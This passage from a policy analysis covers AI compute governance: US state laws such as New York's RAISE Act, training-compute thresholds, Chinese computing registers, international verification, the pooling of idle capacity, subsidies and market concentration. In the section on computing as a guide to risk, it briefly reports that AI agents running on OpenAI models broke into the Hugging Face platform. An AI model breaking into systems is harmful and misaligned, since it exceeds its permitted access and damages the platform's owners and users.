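The New York law is similar but also requires registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which covers the company's owners and contacts rather than its chips. New York has opened its registration website, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*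 (2026). Illinois will require independent compliance audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The federal bill could affect all of these state laws. Its original text would have barred states from adding their own obligations in several areas. As one of its sponsors summarized it in November, the bill would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

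The 90-day run would cross the European threshold but neither of the American ones. California and New York also count the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which improve a model after its main training. The developer would still need to use more than twice as much computing on those as on the original run to reach the 10^26 threshold.

These laws mostly rely on developers to do this calculation themselves. California's lawmakers seem aware of the weakness, since they require the state's technology department to review the definitions each year and consider how far outsiders can verify whether a model is covered. Records from cloud providers would be an obvious way to verify this. A Chinese regulator with a similar law could use site and customer records that California doesn't have.

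### Computing as a guide to risk

An AI safety regulator with accurate records of every large training run would still need to know which runs deserved attention. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models that developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous.

Researchers disagree about whether the amount of computing power used to train a model is a good enough guide to its risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support training compute thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them as a poor measure of risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The paper describes the trade-off behind this disagreement. Regulators can measure training compute reliably but may learn little from it about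 risk, while data on how people use a model can be more informative but harder to collect.

Algorithmic progress lets developers train equally capable models with less computing. For example, if the amount needed halved every year, training a model as capable as the one in the example above would take 7.8 × 10^24 operations after two years. The model would then fall below the European threshold but be no less dangerous.

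Egan and Heim reply that governments should review the threshold regularly, and California's annual review follows this approach. They add that the threshold could also rise if society got better at managing the risks. Review helps, but each time governments lower the threshold, they cover more developers, including many whose models are harmless. The stronger reply is that new abilities are still most likely to appear first in the largest training runs, so a threshold can give early warning of them even if it can't stop them spreading to smaller models later.

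A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or work as an agent with other software. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer uses enough computing when the model runs. The European threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging rules do not address computing used in this way.

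*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four units of computing for inference to every one for training. If the model in the example followed that ratio, its inference would take another 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a training threshold would count only a fifth of the total.

Harm can also come from running a model rather than training it. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soares describes this as an example of the systemic risk the European law addresses. A record of how much computing power was used to train those models would not have revealed the break-in.

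Chinese monitoring has an advantage here because it covers chips regardless of what they are used for. The number of chips running a model gives some idea of how many copies are running. If one copy needed 40 chips, the 10,000 in the example could run 250 copies at once. A sudden increase would be a reason to ask questions, although use of a popular shopping assistant could grow as fast as use of a dangerous model.

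Regulators can therefore reasonably use the amount of compute used to train a model to choose which developers to examine, but it is a poor test of whether the model is safe. Ansari largely agrees and treats thresholds as a "pre-screen". After this screening, a regulator needs model tests and incident reports, which no computing platform can supply.

On present evidence, monitoring gives Chinese officials a good list of the places where someone could train a leading model and, in some cities, a fair idea of who rents them. It does not yet amount to oversight of AI development, partly because officials lack customer-level records for companies' own clusters. The lack of a published link between the monitoring platforms and a safety regulator is probably a larger gap, because the state can already inspect a company's machines but needs a reason to do so.

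Closing that second gap wouldn't take much new technology. China could require developers to notify an AI regulator before any training run above a set size, and let the regulator compare the notices with records from the 52 largest sites. This would give the regulator a better view of dangerous development than minute-by-minute readings from every small data centre.

### Lawful users and commercial secrets

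Almost all users in these records are doing ordinary work. Xiamen's sample data include a fictional school that rents 100 PFLOPS of computing power, all of it on Chinese chips. At full speed, the school would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations and about 32 years to perform 10^26. Its hourly GPU readings may help the city plan capacity, but they are no use for overseeing advanced AI.

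The best reply to the objection about surveillance is to collect less data. A customer that rents under 300 PFLOPS can't reach 10^25 operations within a year, so a safety regulator could ignore it unless the same owner was renting elsewhere. Egan and Heim limit their proposal in this way and expected it to cover only a handful of models in 2023. They also want to avoid the expense of banking checks, which apply to nearly everyone. By one estimate, American institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

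Oversight of inference would be harder to limit. Records of individual requests to a model could reveal a user's illness or political opinions, whereas training records reveal something about a company's plans. Ansari notes that the law on this kind of monitoring is much less developed than the technology. The Xiamen fields cover load and contracts but not what users ask.

Companies worry about what rivals could learn from monitoring data. A rival who saw a developer's hourly load could tell when it had started a large training run, and might estimate when the model would be ready. Contract files would show what the developer paid. Heim and colleagues accept that even technical readings can expose details of a customer's data. They suggest that providers give regulators high-level figures on request and keep detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them.

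The American state laws protect secrets in other ways. California lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. New York exempts incident reports and risk assessments from its freedom of information law. Both approaches protect companies from competitors while leaving the regulator with the information, which is a sensible compromise if the regulator can keep its systems secure. A national platform holding contracts and load data from thousands of companies would be much more attractive to hackers than files on a few large developers.

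### Declarations under an international agreement

Governments might one day agree to limit or report large training runs, and each would then have to convince the others that it was complying. A national register would help a country prepare its declaration, but proving that the declaration was true would be much harder.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking declared uses of computing from finding undeclared ones. A register would help with some parts of this work more than others.

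| Question for the verifier | Possible contribution of a register | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work produce the declared model? | Site, customer and amount of computing | A rerun of part of the work |
| Does the model have the properties its developer claims? | None | Confidential access to the model, data and code |
| Does the declaration cover all use of known data centres? | Number of chips and their load | Independent readings from chips, networks or power supplies |
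| Are there hidden data centres? | A list to compare with other evidence | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |

The register would be hard to use for international verification, mainly because the state under inspection would have compiled it. A Chinese ministry can punish a company for a false entry, but an American inspector would have to consider the possibility that the ministry had ordered the false entry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly describes customer checks as a step toward a register of chip use, but unlikely to apply to international verification.

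Stronger proposals would therefore put outsiders or their equipment inside the data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have countries accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. It compares this with the round-the-clock surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly uses at nuclear sites. Inspectors would also have data centres rerun declared work to check whether it gave the declared result.

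Rerunning a one per cent sample of the 90-day run would occupy only 1,000 chips for nine days. But the developer would have to keep its training data, settings, saved versions of the model from different stages, and the starting values for any random choices. Xiamen's platform collects none of these, and a developer would be reluctant to show them to a foreign rival.

A register could still be useful before any agreement was signed. Years of regular readings would make it harder for a state to invent a consistent false history later, particularly if it had published some of the totals. An agreement that limited chips would also need an inventory of individual cards, like Xiamen's. But China would first have to reconcile its official totals, which in June 2026 differed by the equivalent of 21 clusters like the one in the example.

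China's government might also prefer not to share a full inventory, because it would reveal how many restricted Nvidia chips the country has and how far it depends on them. Other countries would be similarly reluctant to disclose their military and intelligence computers.

Verifying how states run models looks even harder than verifying how they train them. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that fifteen already had commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. This is one researcher's assessment, but it makes sense because most of the methods depend on the operator's cooperation, and here the operator would be the party under suspicion.

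Training across many sites could make an agreement more intrusive. *The Closing Window* suggests that if developers could build dangerous models on several small clusters, governments might have to lower the size threshold for monitoring. China's annual register already covers centres with room for about 200 H100s, so China would have less to change than a country that had never counted such centres.

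## Whether pooling widens access to computing

Chinese officials also defend the national computing network as a way to help people who can't afford their own chips. In April 2026 MIIT launched a campaign to make low-cost computing available to small and medium-sized companies by 2028, according to MLex's *China unveils plan to expand low-cost computing for SMEs by 2028* (2026). Owners would offer idle chips through shared platforms, and small companies would rent as much computing power as they need.

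Pooling widens access only if there is idle capacity and it suits the work that people can't currently get done. A shared platform must also make that capacity cheaper or easier to reach, and the benefit must go to small users rather than data-centre owners or large customers.

### How much capacity is idle

Warnings of a glut go back to at least October 2024. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported that the NDRC-affiliated State Information Centre had found processor use on privately held servers to be under 5%. The figure was for ordinary processors, not AI chips. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing wanted a state-run cloud service to sell surplus computing power. The version in Malay Mail (2025) cites four sources who put data centres' utilisation at around 20–30%, but it doesn't define the rate.

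Two 2026 articles give more recent estimates. *全国500座智算中心*, published by 虎嗅网, cites CAICT and the server maker Inspur. *警惕算力泡沫*, by the blogger 科技四少, quotes a manager at Tencent Cloud.

| Period | Utilisation | Measure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Under 5% | Processor use on privately held servers | State Information Centre |
| 2024 | Up 40% on average | Undefined, at connected centres | National Supercomputing Internet |
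| Mid-2025 | 20–30% | Undefined | Four unnamed sources, through Reuters |
| 2025 | 36.8% | Card-hours used out of card-hours available | CAICT |
| 2025–26 | About 30% | Undefined average for AI computing centres | Inspur |
| May 2026 | From under 50% to full load | Undefined, across the network | National Supercomputing Internet |
| June 2026 | Under 30% | Share of GPUs' rated speed put to use | Tencent Cloud |
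| June 2026 | Under 60% | Undefined average for AI computing centres | Infinigence |
| June 2026 | 71.4% | Undefined national rate | MIIT |

The two figures for the National Supercomputing Internet come only from the network. Tencent Cloud, Inspur and Infinigence, which also supplied figures, sell computing, servers or software. Infinigence's business is combining different chips, so it gains if customers believe that many chips are idle.

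CAICT's utilization figure is the most useful because it is clearly defined. In 2025 China had about 3.8 billion card-hours available and used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. A card available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours is equivalent to about 434,000 cards. Official capacity in mid-2025 was equivalent to 788,000 H100s, which would mean even more cards if many were slower Chinese ones. CAICT's count therefore probably leaves out a large part of the country's chips, perhaps including those that internet companies keep for themselves. If the omitted chips are used more than the counted ones, the national rate is higher than 36.8%.

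The Tencent Cloud manager, Zhang Jin, split the loss into two parts:

share of rated speed in use = 0.6 (how fast the GPUs run) × 0.5 (how full they are) = 0.3

A dispatch platform can mainly improve the second number, by finding more customers. Even if it found work for every chip, the GPUs would still run at only 60% of their rated speed, and raising that would take better software and engineering. 科技四少 concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is wasted. This overstates the waste, because no data centre runs real work at full rated speed.

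MIIT's 71.4% may measure rack space rather than use of the chips, in which case it would not contradict the low estimates. 聯合新聞網 reported that CAICT found only seven provinces had filled more than 75% of their racks, so 71.4% would be a believable national average for the share of racks filled.

The National Supercomputing Internet's claim to be running at full load, which state television repeated in May 2026, is harder to accept. China Securities Journal carried an earlier claim that utilisation at connected centres rose by an average of 40% in 2024. A 40% rise from 50% could mean 70% or 90%, depending on whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. If the network were at full load, a new customer would have no free capacity to rent.

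There is still good reason to believe a lot of capacity is idle. The low estimates of utilisation come from sources with different interests, and local governments have behaved as if they were short of customers. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled data-centre projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

### Why some companies still can't get enough

Large AI companies, by contrast, describe a shortage of computing power. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle, according to 虎嗅网. Tencent's Dowson Tong told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that his company had never had quite enough computing power, and that none of the chipmakers he dealt with could make enough chips to meet demand.

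Prices support their accounts. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by nearly 40% in six months, and big cloud companies mostly raised their prices for AI computing by 5–50% in early 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *量價齊升 陸算力租賃Q1業績狂飆* (2026).

These prices have not drawn customers to the empty data centres, mainly because the idle chips are often not the ones customers want. 郭 (2026) reports in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are almost fully occupied, while most centres with lesser-known brands stand idle. Some high-end cards are still worth 70% of their original price after five years. In November 2026, Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, blamed local state companies for buying low-end and mid-range chips before they had found customers.

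Timing made the problem worse. A computing centre usually takes two or three years to build, and many of the current ones were designed for storing data or training models. Demand has since moved toward inference, which often needs faster responses and different software.

However, one of 郭's figures exaggerates the shortage. He compares capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS in June with estimated demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026 and finds a gap of about 17%. The demand figure matches IDC and Inspur's forecast of Chinese capacity for that year, so the gap is probably just the growth they expected in the second half of 2026.

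### Which unmet demand the idle chips could serve

Most idle chips won't help a company like Tencent train its largest models. They could be much more useful to a small company that needs a few chips to run or adapt an existing model.

A small company's program may not run on an unfamiliar chip, and the company is less likely than Tencent to have engineers who can fix it. Data centre staff sometimes lack the expertise too. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily on computing shortages and idle chips, describes centres whose operators didn't understand the chips' basic software. Utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers came on site and raised it above 80%. The chips and their location hadn't changed, so the improvement came from better engineering rather than a national platform.

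**Location.** 郭 compares each region's official share of capacity with market estimates of its share of demand.

| Region | Share of AI computing capacity, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

If these estimates are right, the west's share of the country's capacity exceeds its share of demand by nearly 22 percentage points. That gap is about 470 EFLOPS, more than four times what the NDA's platform could schedule at the end of 2025.

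Economic Daily and 郭 both argue that network delay stops the west from serving customers who need immediate answers. 郭 mentions delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, far above the official 20 milliseconds between provinces and hubs. The official figure may exclude the slower local connections at each end. But even a 100-millisecond delay would allow most of what a small company does with a language model.

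By 郭's figures, the best centres with around 1,000 cards reach 60–85% server utilisation, compared with 25–40% for clusters of 10,000 cards or more. Most state-owned or western centres with around 1,000 cards reach only 25–45%. Centres with fewer than 500 cards are in a price war, and most lose money. A company that needs four chips could use a centre of any size, and might get a good price from the smallest, but a developer that needs 10,000 linked chips could not use twenty small centres with different hardware instead.

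Pooling is therefore more likely to help small users than to relieve the shortage at the largest AI companies, though officials often present the two groups' needs as the same problem.

### Supermarkets and banks

A computing supermarket is an online shop where different providers list standard products with prices, and customers pay by the card-hour, core-hour or token. Inner Mongolia, Hangzhou and Shanghai had them by July 2026, according to AFPBB News. Customers don't have to contact providers one by one. A supermarket can also lower prices if the products are similar enough to compare, but so far they often aren't.

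Computing banks are more experimental. The first pilot began in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, in May 2026. In September CAICT announced a programme with ten partners, including Bank of China and a Shanghai internet exchange, to put both supermarkets and banks into practice. National Business Daily's *算力摆上货架* (2026) describes how a bank would operate:

1. A company deposits idle capacity by letting the bank offer it to others.
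2. The bank meters the capacity and records a credit.
3. The company later withdraws computing, possibly in another region.
4. Companies with a good credit score can use computing first and pay afterwards.

Depositing computing power is unlike depositing money because computing power cannot be stored. If a chip is idle tonight, the computing it could have done tonight is lost. A deposit is therefore a claim on the future use of somebody else's chips, and the bank can honour it only if enough chips are free when the depositor wants them. If companies all deposit capacity at night and withdraw it on weekday mornings, the bank will have to buy capacity at the busiest time or make them wait.

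The bank also needs an exchange rate between chips. At rated speed, a deposit of 1,000 card-hours on the Huawei cards in Xiamen's worked example equals about 280 hours on an H100. A depositor's program might run much better or worse than rated speed suggests, so the same rate could be fair to one depositor and unfair to another. Ying Zhiwei, an executive at the chipmaker Hygon, compares different hardware to different currencies and says that a bank needs common units to make idle capacity circulate, according to 聯合新聞網. The general manager of the Shanghai exchange says it is working on such a measure and expects standards to develop gradually.

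### One company's bill with a subsidy

Vouchers and similar subsidies directly lower the price users pay for computing. In June 2025 Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, published *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）*, a trial policy that offers users up to 1 million yuan. Companies, universities and research institutes qualify if they use an accredited public platform for work such as AI research or model development. They apply once a year based on the previous year's results, so the subsidy is a refund rather than a voucher they can spend in advance.

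Fang Lei told China Securities Journal about small and medium-sized customers that spent around 2 million yuan a year on his company's platform. At his price of 18 yuan per unit, that buys the equivalent of about four H100s running all year. If such a customer were in Yuzhong and the district had accredited the platform, its yearly bill would be:

| Case | Payment to provider | Refund | Final cost |
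|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 2 million yuan | 0 | 2 million yuan |
| Largest possible subsidy | 2 million yuan | 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan |

The policy sets a ceiling but no rate, so the company can't know in advance where its cost will fall between these two figures. Whatever the final cost, it needs the full 2 million yuan first. The district also considers revenue, investment and contribution to employment when it decides the amount. All three are likely to favour larger companies, which works against the policy if its purpose is to help small ones.

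Paying by use may save customers much more than the subsidy does. Fang says these customers would otherwise have needed rental contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, because demand from their own users is unpredictable. The comparison comes from a company advertising its pricing, and he doesn't say how long the contracts would last. Still, renting dozens of chips and using them only occasionally is expensive. A private provider solved this problem with a different price plan, without a national pool of machines.

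Public budgets for vouchers are small relative to the capacity they are meant to fill. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers and 20 million for vouchers to use AI models, according to 廉 (2026). At Fang's price, 50 million yuan would pay for about 100 H100s for a year, while the city has AI capacity equivalent to about 120,000. The vouchers could make a real difference to a few dozen companies, but they can't fill much of the city's data-centre capacity.

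### Registered companies and actual users

林 reported that the China Computing Power Platform had more than 10,000 registered companies in September 2026. It had just over 1,000 at the end of July 2025. Over the same period, the number of providers rose from more than 100 to more than 200. All these numbers come from the platform's operators.

Registration is a poor measure of access because it may only mean that someone opened an account. The operators' announcement doesn't include how many companies bought anything, how much computing they used or how many came back. Sichuan's platform lists far more computing than its ten or so customers use. Chongqing's target of more than 10,000 companies "using computing" by 2027 is better, but its plan would need to define use for the count to be meaningful.

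The evidence from the National Supercomputing Internet is stronger because it reported how much computing it supplied as well as how many accounts it had. State television reported that the network's customers included a small weather-forecasting company in Beijing. But universities or a few large users could have used most of the 10 billion core-hours, and the network would have to publish use by type of customer to show how much went to small companies.

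Local platforms often limit access by location. Under Shanghai's call for partners, suppliers serve users in the city, and organisations applying as users must be established there. This is reasonable for a city spending its own money, but it doesn't help start-ups in poorer provinces. Even within Shanghai, the municipal platform managed only about a sixth of the city's AI computing capacity in January 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026).

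Small companies may also need technical help more than they need chips. Zhang Aihui, a vice-president of the company that will run dispatch for CAICT's new programme, told National Business Daily that they often don't know how to choose, schedule or maintain computing. His company wants to match them with machines automatically and help them adapt models. He has an interest in selling these services, but he is probably right that a list of 2,000 products is of little use to a business with no AI engineers.

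Many small companies avoid the problem by paying to use a finished model instead of renting chips. The economist Xu Xiang told the same conference that small companies mostly call outside models over the internet. In September 2026 the AI company Zhipu opened a shop on Tmall, an online marketplace, to sell subscriptions by the token, and several competitors followed. China's three big telecom operators also sell token plans. Paying for an outside model is probably the easiest way for a small company to use AI, but the company often ends up buying from the large providers that are short of chips.

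### Prices, waiting times and refusals

Better evidence of access would show whether small users pay less, wait less and are refused less often. The available evidence shows prices rising, at least for high-end chips. If the company in the example faced the 40% increase in H100 contract prices, its bill would rise from 2 million to 2.8 million yuan, which would cancel out most of even the largest Yuzhong subsidy. Prices on the public platforms may have moved differently, but nobody can check unless the operators publish past prices.

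Large customers can also protect themselves with long contracts. Litong Electronics, which rents out computing, has a three-year agreement with Tencent worth 5 billion yuan. That is about 1.7 billion yuan a year, more than thirty times Hohhot's voucher budget. The leading rental companies get much of their business from a few such customers, so the best new chips may never appear in a computing supermarket.

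On waiting times, there is a good theoretical case for pooling. Suppose two identical centres each run one job at a time and are busy 80% of the time. Under the standard assumptions of random arrivals and variable job lengths, the average job waits for

0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 times the average job length

If the centres share one queue, this falls to

0.8² ÷ (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.8 times the average job length

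The wait falls because a job no longer has to queue at one centre while the other is free. Real centres run many jobs at once, but the same reasoning applies. A supermarket can provide part of this benefit if it shows which centres are free. The full benefit requires a shared queue, which most Chinese platforms haven't been shown to have. Their published figures also don't include average waits, so outsiders can't check whether customers get their results sooner.

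Economic Daily reported in November 2026 that a leading model company had stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to the limit of its computing capacity. This is the clearest recorded case of users being turned away, though it happened outside the public platforms. Idle chips elsewhere evidently didn't relieve the shortage quickly enough. A public platform could collect similar evidence by recording how many requests it couldn't fill and why.

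The evidence so far suggests that shared platforms make it easier for some small users to find computing, and that paying by use can make it affordable. There is little sign yet that pooling has lowered prices or released much of the idle capacity.

### Whether subsidies reward overbuilding

A common objection is that public money created the idle capacity and more subsidies will add to it. 虎嗅网 explains that local governments judge projects by investment, racks and PFLOPS, while companies care about the price of a card-hour and the cost of running a model. An official can therefore meet every target with a data centre that hardly anyone uses. One county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre.

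Spending grew quickly under these incentives. Reuters found that state procurement for computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments tended to build without considering real demand, because they expected the state and state-owned companies to buy the computing power.

National dispatch could give local officials less reason to find customers before building a computing centre, if they believe a platform will find customers for an empty one. User subsidies can have a similar effect when they are tied to approved platforms. Yuzhong also pays builders up to 2 million yuan for a new computing project, twice the maximum for a user. Investment size and computing capacity both count toward the award.

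Officials reply that the government now controls construction more strictly. MIIT's vice-minister, Zhang Yunming, promised in April 2026 to guide building "on demand and in order", according to 中評社's *中國智能算力規模達1882EFLOPS*. The NDRC had already begun a national assessment in 2025, tightened scrutiny of new projects and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the policy told Reuters that the NDRC would require new projects to have a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use. Study Times accepts that the industry will keep growing but calls for the market to decide where resources go and for more state control over reckless building.

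These measures address the right problem, but construction has hardly slowed. In June 2026, China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Hohhot hopes to more than triple its total computing capacity in 2026, even though 廉, in an otherwise admiring article, says the city still has to improve utilisation.

Some new construction is reasonable when good chips are scarce, and a centre that sits idle because few customers want its chips doesn't prove that the next one will fail. Economic Daily suggests approving new centres only after they have specific uses and agreements with customers, and giving vouchers to users instead of subsidies to builders. The vouchers would work best if companies could spend them with any competent provider, including one in another province. Local governments would then have to accept that some of their money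 would go to data centres elsewhere.

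## What the system concentrates and in whose hands

A platform that sends customers to idle chips also sends money to the chips' owners, so whoever runs the platform has some power over those owners. Measuring only how much the biggest companies own misses this power. A national computing system can concentrate ownership of the machines, their location, control over routing (which jobs go to which machines, and in what order) and information about everyone's capacity and customers.

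Even for a single cluster, one company can design the chips and another can sell time on them. In April 2026 Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom's Guangdong branch opened a cluster of 10,000 Alibaba-designed chips in Shaoguan, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. Alibaba is a private company, but the state carrier China Telecom sells time on the chips to small companies, by the card-hour, through its own computing supermarket. Shaoguan is in one of the eight national hubs.

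### Who owns the capacity

China's three state telecom carriers together have about 30% of the market for public cloud infrastructure (rented computing, storage and networking), according to an estimate in a 虎嗅网 column based on IDC's figures for the second half of 2025. Alibaba alone has almost as much.

The carriers have a smaller share of AI services. China Telecom was the only carrier among the five largest AI cloud providers in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in UDN's *阿里雲火爆 市占第一名…去年衝上38%* (2026). The shares below for the largest American companies are of the world market and come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

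| Market | Largest private companies | Chinese state carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud infrastructure in China, second half of 2025 | Alibaba 27.9%, Huawei 9.5% | About 30% together |
| AI cloud in China, 2025 | Alibaba 38.1%, ByteDance's Volcano Engine 20.4%, Baidu 9.4%, Tencent 6.3% | China Telecom 5.9% |
| Cloud infrastructure worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Not among the leaders |

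Estimates of Chinese cloud companies' market shares depend heavily on what each research firm counts, so a gap of a few percentage points between two companies means little. Gartner gave Alibaba 32.8% of the infrastructure market for 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba Cloud’s China IaaS share hits 32.8% on AI demand* (2026), and Omdia gave it 36% for the third quarter of that year. Estimates of Huawei's share range from IDC's 9.5% to the 17% in an Omdia release on Business Wire.

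Alibaba's cloud business is growing faster than the cloud and computing businesses of the three telecom carriers. China Telecom's cloud revenue rose 7.8% to 61.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *China Telecom interim profit down 15pc, slashes dividend by 11pc* (2026). China Mobile's computing revenue rose 14% to 52.9 billion yuan, and China Unicom's rose 13% to 41.9 billion, according to China Unicom's announcement *中國聯通上半年算力收入升13%* (2026). Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 45% to 48.4 billion yuan in the second quarter alone, according to Sina's *阿里云二季度营收484.37亿元增长45%，AI收入连续12季三位数增长如何兑现？* (2026).

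The carriers' totals include some revenue from data centres and business software, so they aren't strictly comparable with Alibaba's. But the state's share of the cloud market is probably shrinking, even as its ministries connect more machines to their platforms. Amazon's cloud revenue, $46 billion in the third quarter, was still more than six times Alibaba's in the second.

Capacity figures are scarcer. China Mobile had 112,700 PFLOPS of intelligent computing in mid-2026 (张, 2026, *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%*). That is about 5% of the national total. China Telecom's chairman said in December that the company had six clusters of at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips each (IThome). Cloud revenue figures also leave out the chips that companies such as ByteDance use for their own models, so private companies may hold more of China's AI capacity than their cloud shares suggest.

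### The Herfindahl index and what it misses

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. It runs from nearly zero, for a market with very many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For owners with 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's chips, it is

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

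The index for China depends on whether the state carriers are counted as one owner or three. If China Telecom and China Mobile split their joint 22.2% evenly and China Unicom has about 8%, counting them as three gives an index for public cloud infrastructure of between 1,180 and 1,460, depending on the sizes of the companies without published shares. Counting them as one raises it to between 1,770 and 2,060. Counting them separately is better for predicting prices, because they compete for customers, but counting them as one is better for judging how much capacity the state could direct as their controlling shareholder.

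China's AI cloud market scores at least 2,030 even when each company is counted separately, because Alibaba and ByteDance are so large. The world cloud market scores at least 1,340. Its three leaders were slightly less dominant than a year earlier, when Amazon's share was three points higher and Google's three points lower, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

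The index can also measure where chips are or how jobs are routed, which shows how one kind of concentration can change while another stays the same.

| Arrangement | Ownership | Location | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three owners with 50%, 30% and 20%, each in its own city with its own queue | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| The same owners, all in one city | 3,800 | 10,000 | 3,800 |
| The same owners in separate cities, with one platform routing every job | 3,800 | 3,800 | 10,000 |
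| Ten equal owners in ten cities, with one platform routing every job | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A competition regulator who looked only at ownership would see no change when the platform took over routing in the third arrangement. In the fourth, the same regulator would see a very competitive market, even though one body could decide which of the ten owners got any work.

The index can't measure how concentrated information is, because any number of agencies, companies and thieves can hold the same list of chips, and their shares wouldn't add up to 100%.

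### Many owners in a few places

The eight national hubs had more than 80% of China's intelligent computing in March 2026. It is hard to tell whether that share is rising. Official figures quoted by Global Times imply that the hubs had about 174 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in early 2025, or 23% of MIIT's national total at the time. New construction alone can't have raised the hubs' share from 23% to 80% in a year, so the sources must have measured capacity differently.

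A hub also covers a large area, so one faulty substation won't cut power to the whole Yangtze delta hub. The risk is greater within the clusters and on the largest campuses. More than a dozen companies have data-centre projects in the city of Ulanqab, where Envision's million-GPU campus has a planned capacity of two gigawatts. If Envision filled the campus with chips as fast as the H100, the campus would hold 1,000 EFLOPS, equal to nearly 40% of China's computing capacity in September 2026.

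Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that a campus this size needs its own wind farms and transmission lines. These make the campus less dependent on the public grid, but a fault on a dedicated line could affect every company there. Losing two gigawatts of demand in a second would also cause a problem for the grid.

Some computing power is also concentrated outside the hubs. Sugon 8000, the 100,000-card system in Zhengzhou, occupies just 2,000 square metres. Its chief designer, Li Bin, told Global Times (2026) that it could handle 5–10% of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else. If AI services across the country came to rely on it, a fire in that one building could slow them.

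Clustering chips makes the worst loss larger, though it doesn't necessarily raise the average loss. Suppose any site has a 1% chance of a long failure each year. A country with all its chips at one site loses an average of 1% of its capacity a year, and so does a country with ten equal sites. But the first country loses everything when its site fails. The second will almost never lose more than a tenth or two of its capacity at once, and its other sites may have room for the displaced jobs.

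The amount of room depends on how busy the machines are. If a fraction *f* of capacity fails and every site was busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the surviving sites can take all the work when

*f* × *u* ≤ (1 − *f*) × (1 − *u*), which simplifies to *f* ≤ 1 − *u*

At MIIT's national utilisation rate of 71.4%, the country could in principle lose up to 28.6% of its capacity without dropping any work. Losing Inner Mongolia, which has about one-seventh of the total, would stay well within that limit. At the same rate, the region would have had roughly 220 EFLOPS of work to move in June 2026, and other regions would have had about 540 EFLOPS free.

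This is a good argument for national dispatch, but the 110 EFLOPS that the NDA's platform could schedule at the end of 2025 would cover only half of that work, even if every machine were idle. Customers would also need a copy of their data outside Inner Mongolia.

Ordinary reliability figures are weak evidence of the risk of such disasters. CAICT's *云计算产业发展研究报告（2026年）* found that the leading cloud providers' availability zones were working more than 99.98% of the time each month. That allows less than nine minutes of downtime a month, but half a year of monitoring would probably miss a flood that happens once in fifty years.

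A deliberate attack is different because the attacker chooses the site, and the country's 52 largest sites would be hard to hide. Moving capacity west takes some of it away from the exposed coast but puts more of it on a few inland campuses. Smaller sites near users would spread the risk, although they can't replace a large training cluster. The head of the NDA has named edge computing, which uses such sites, as a priority, according to CGTN.

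### What a scheduler could do

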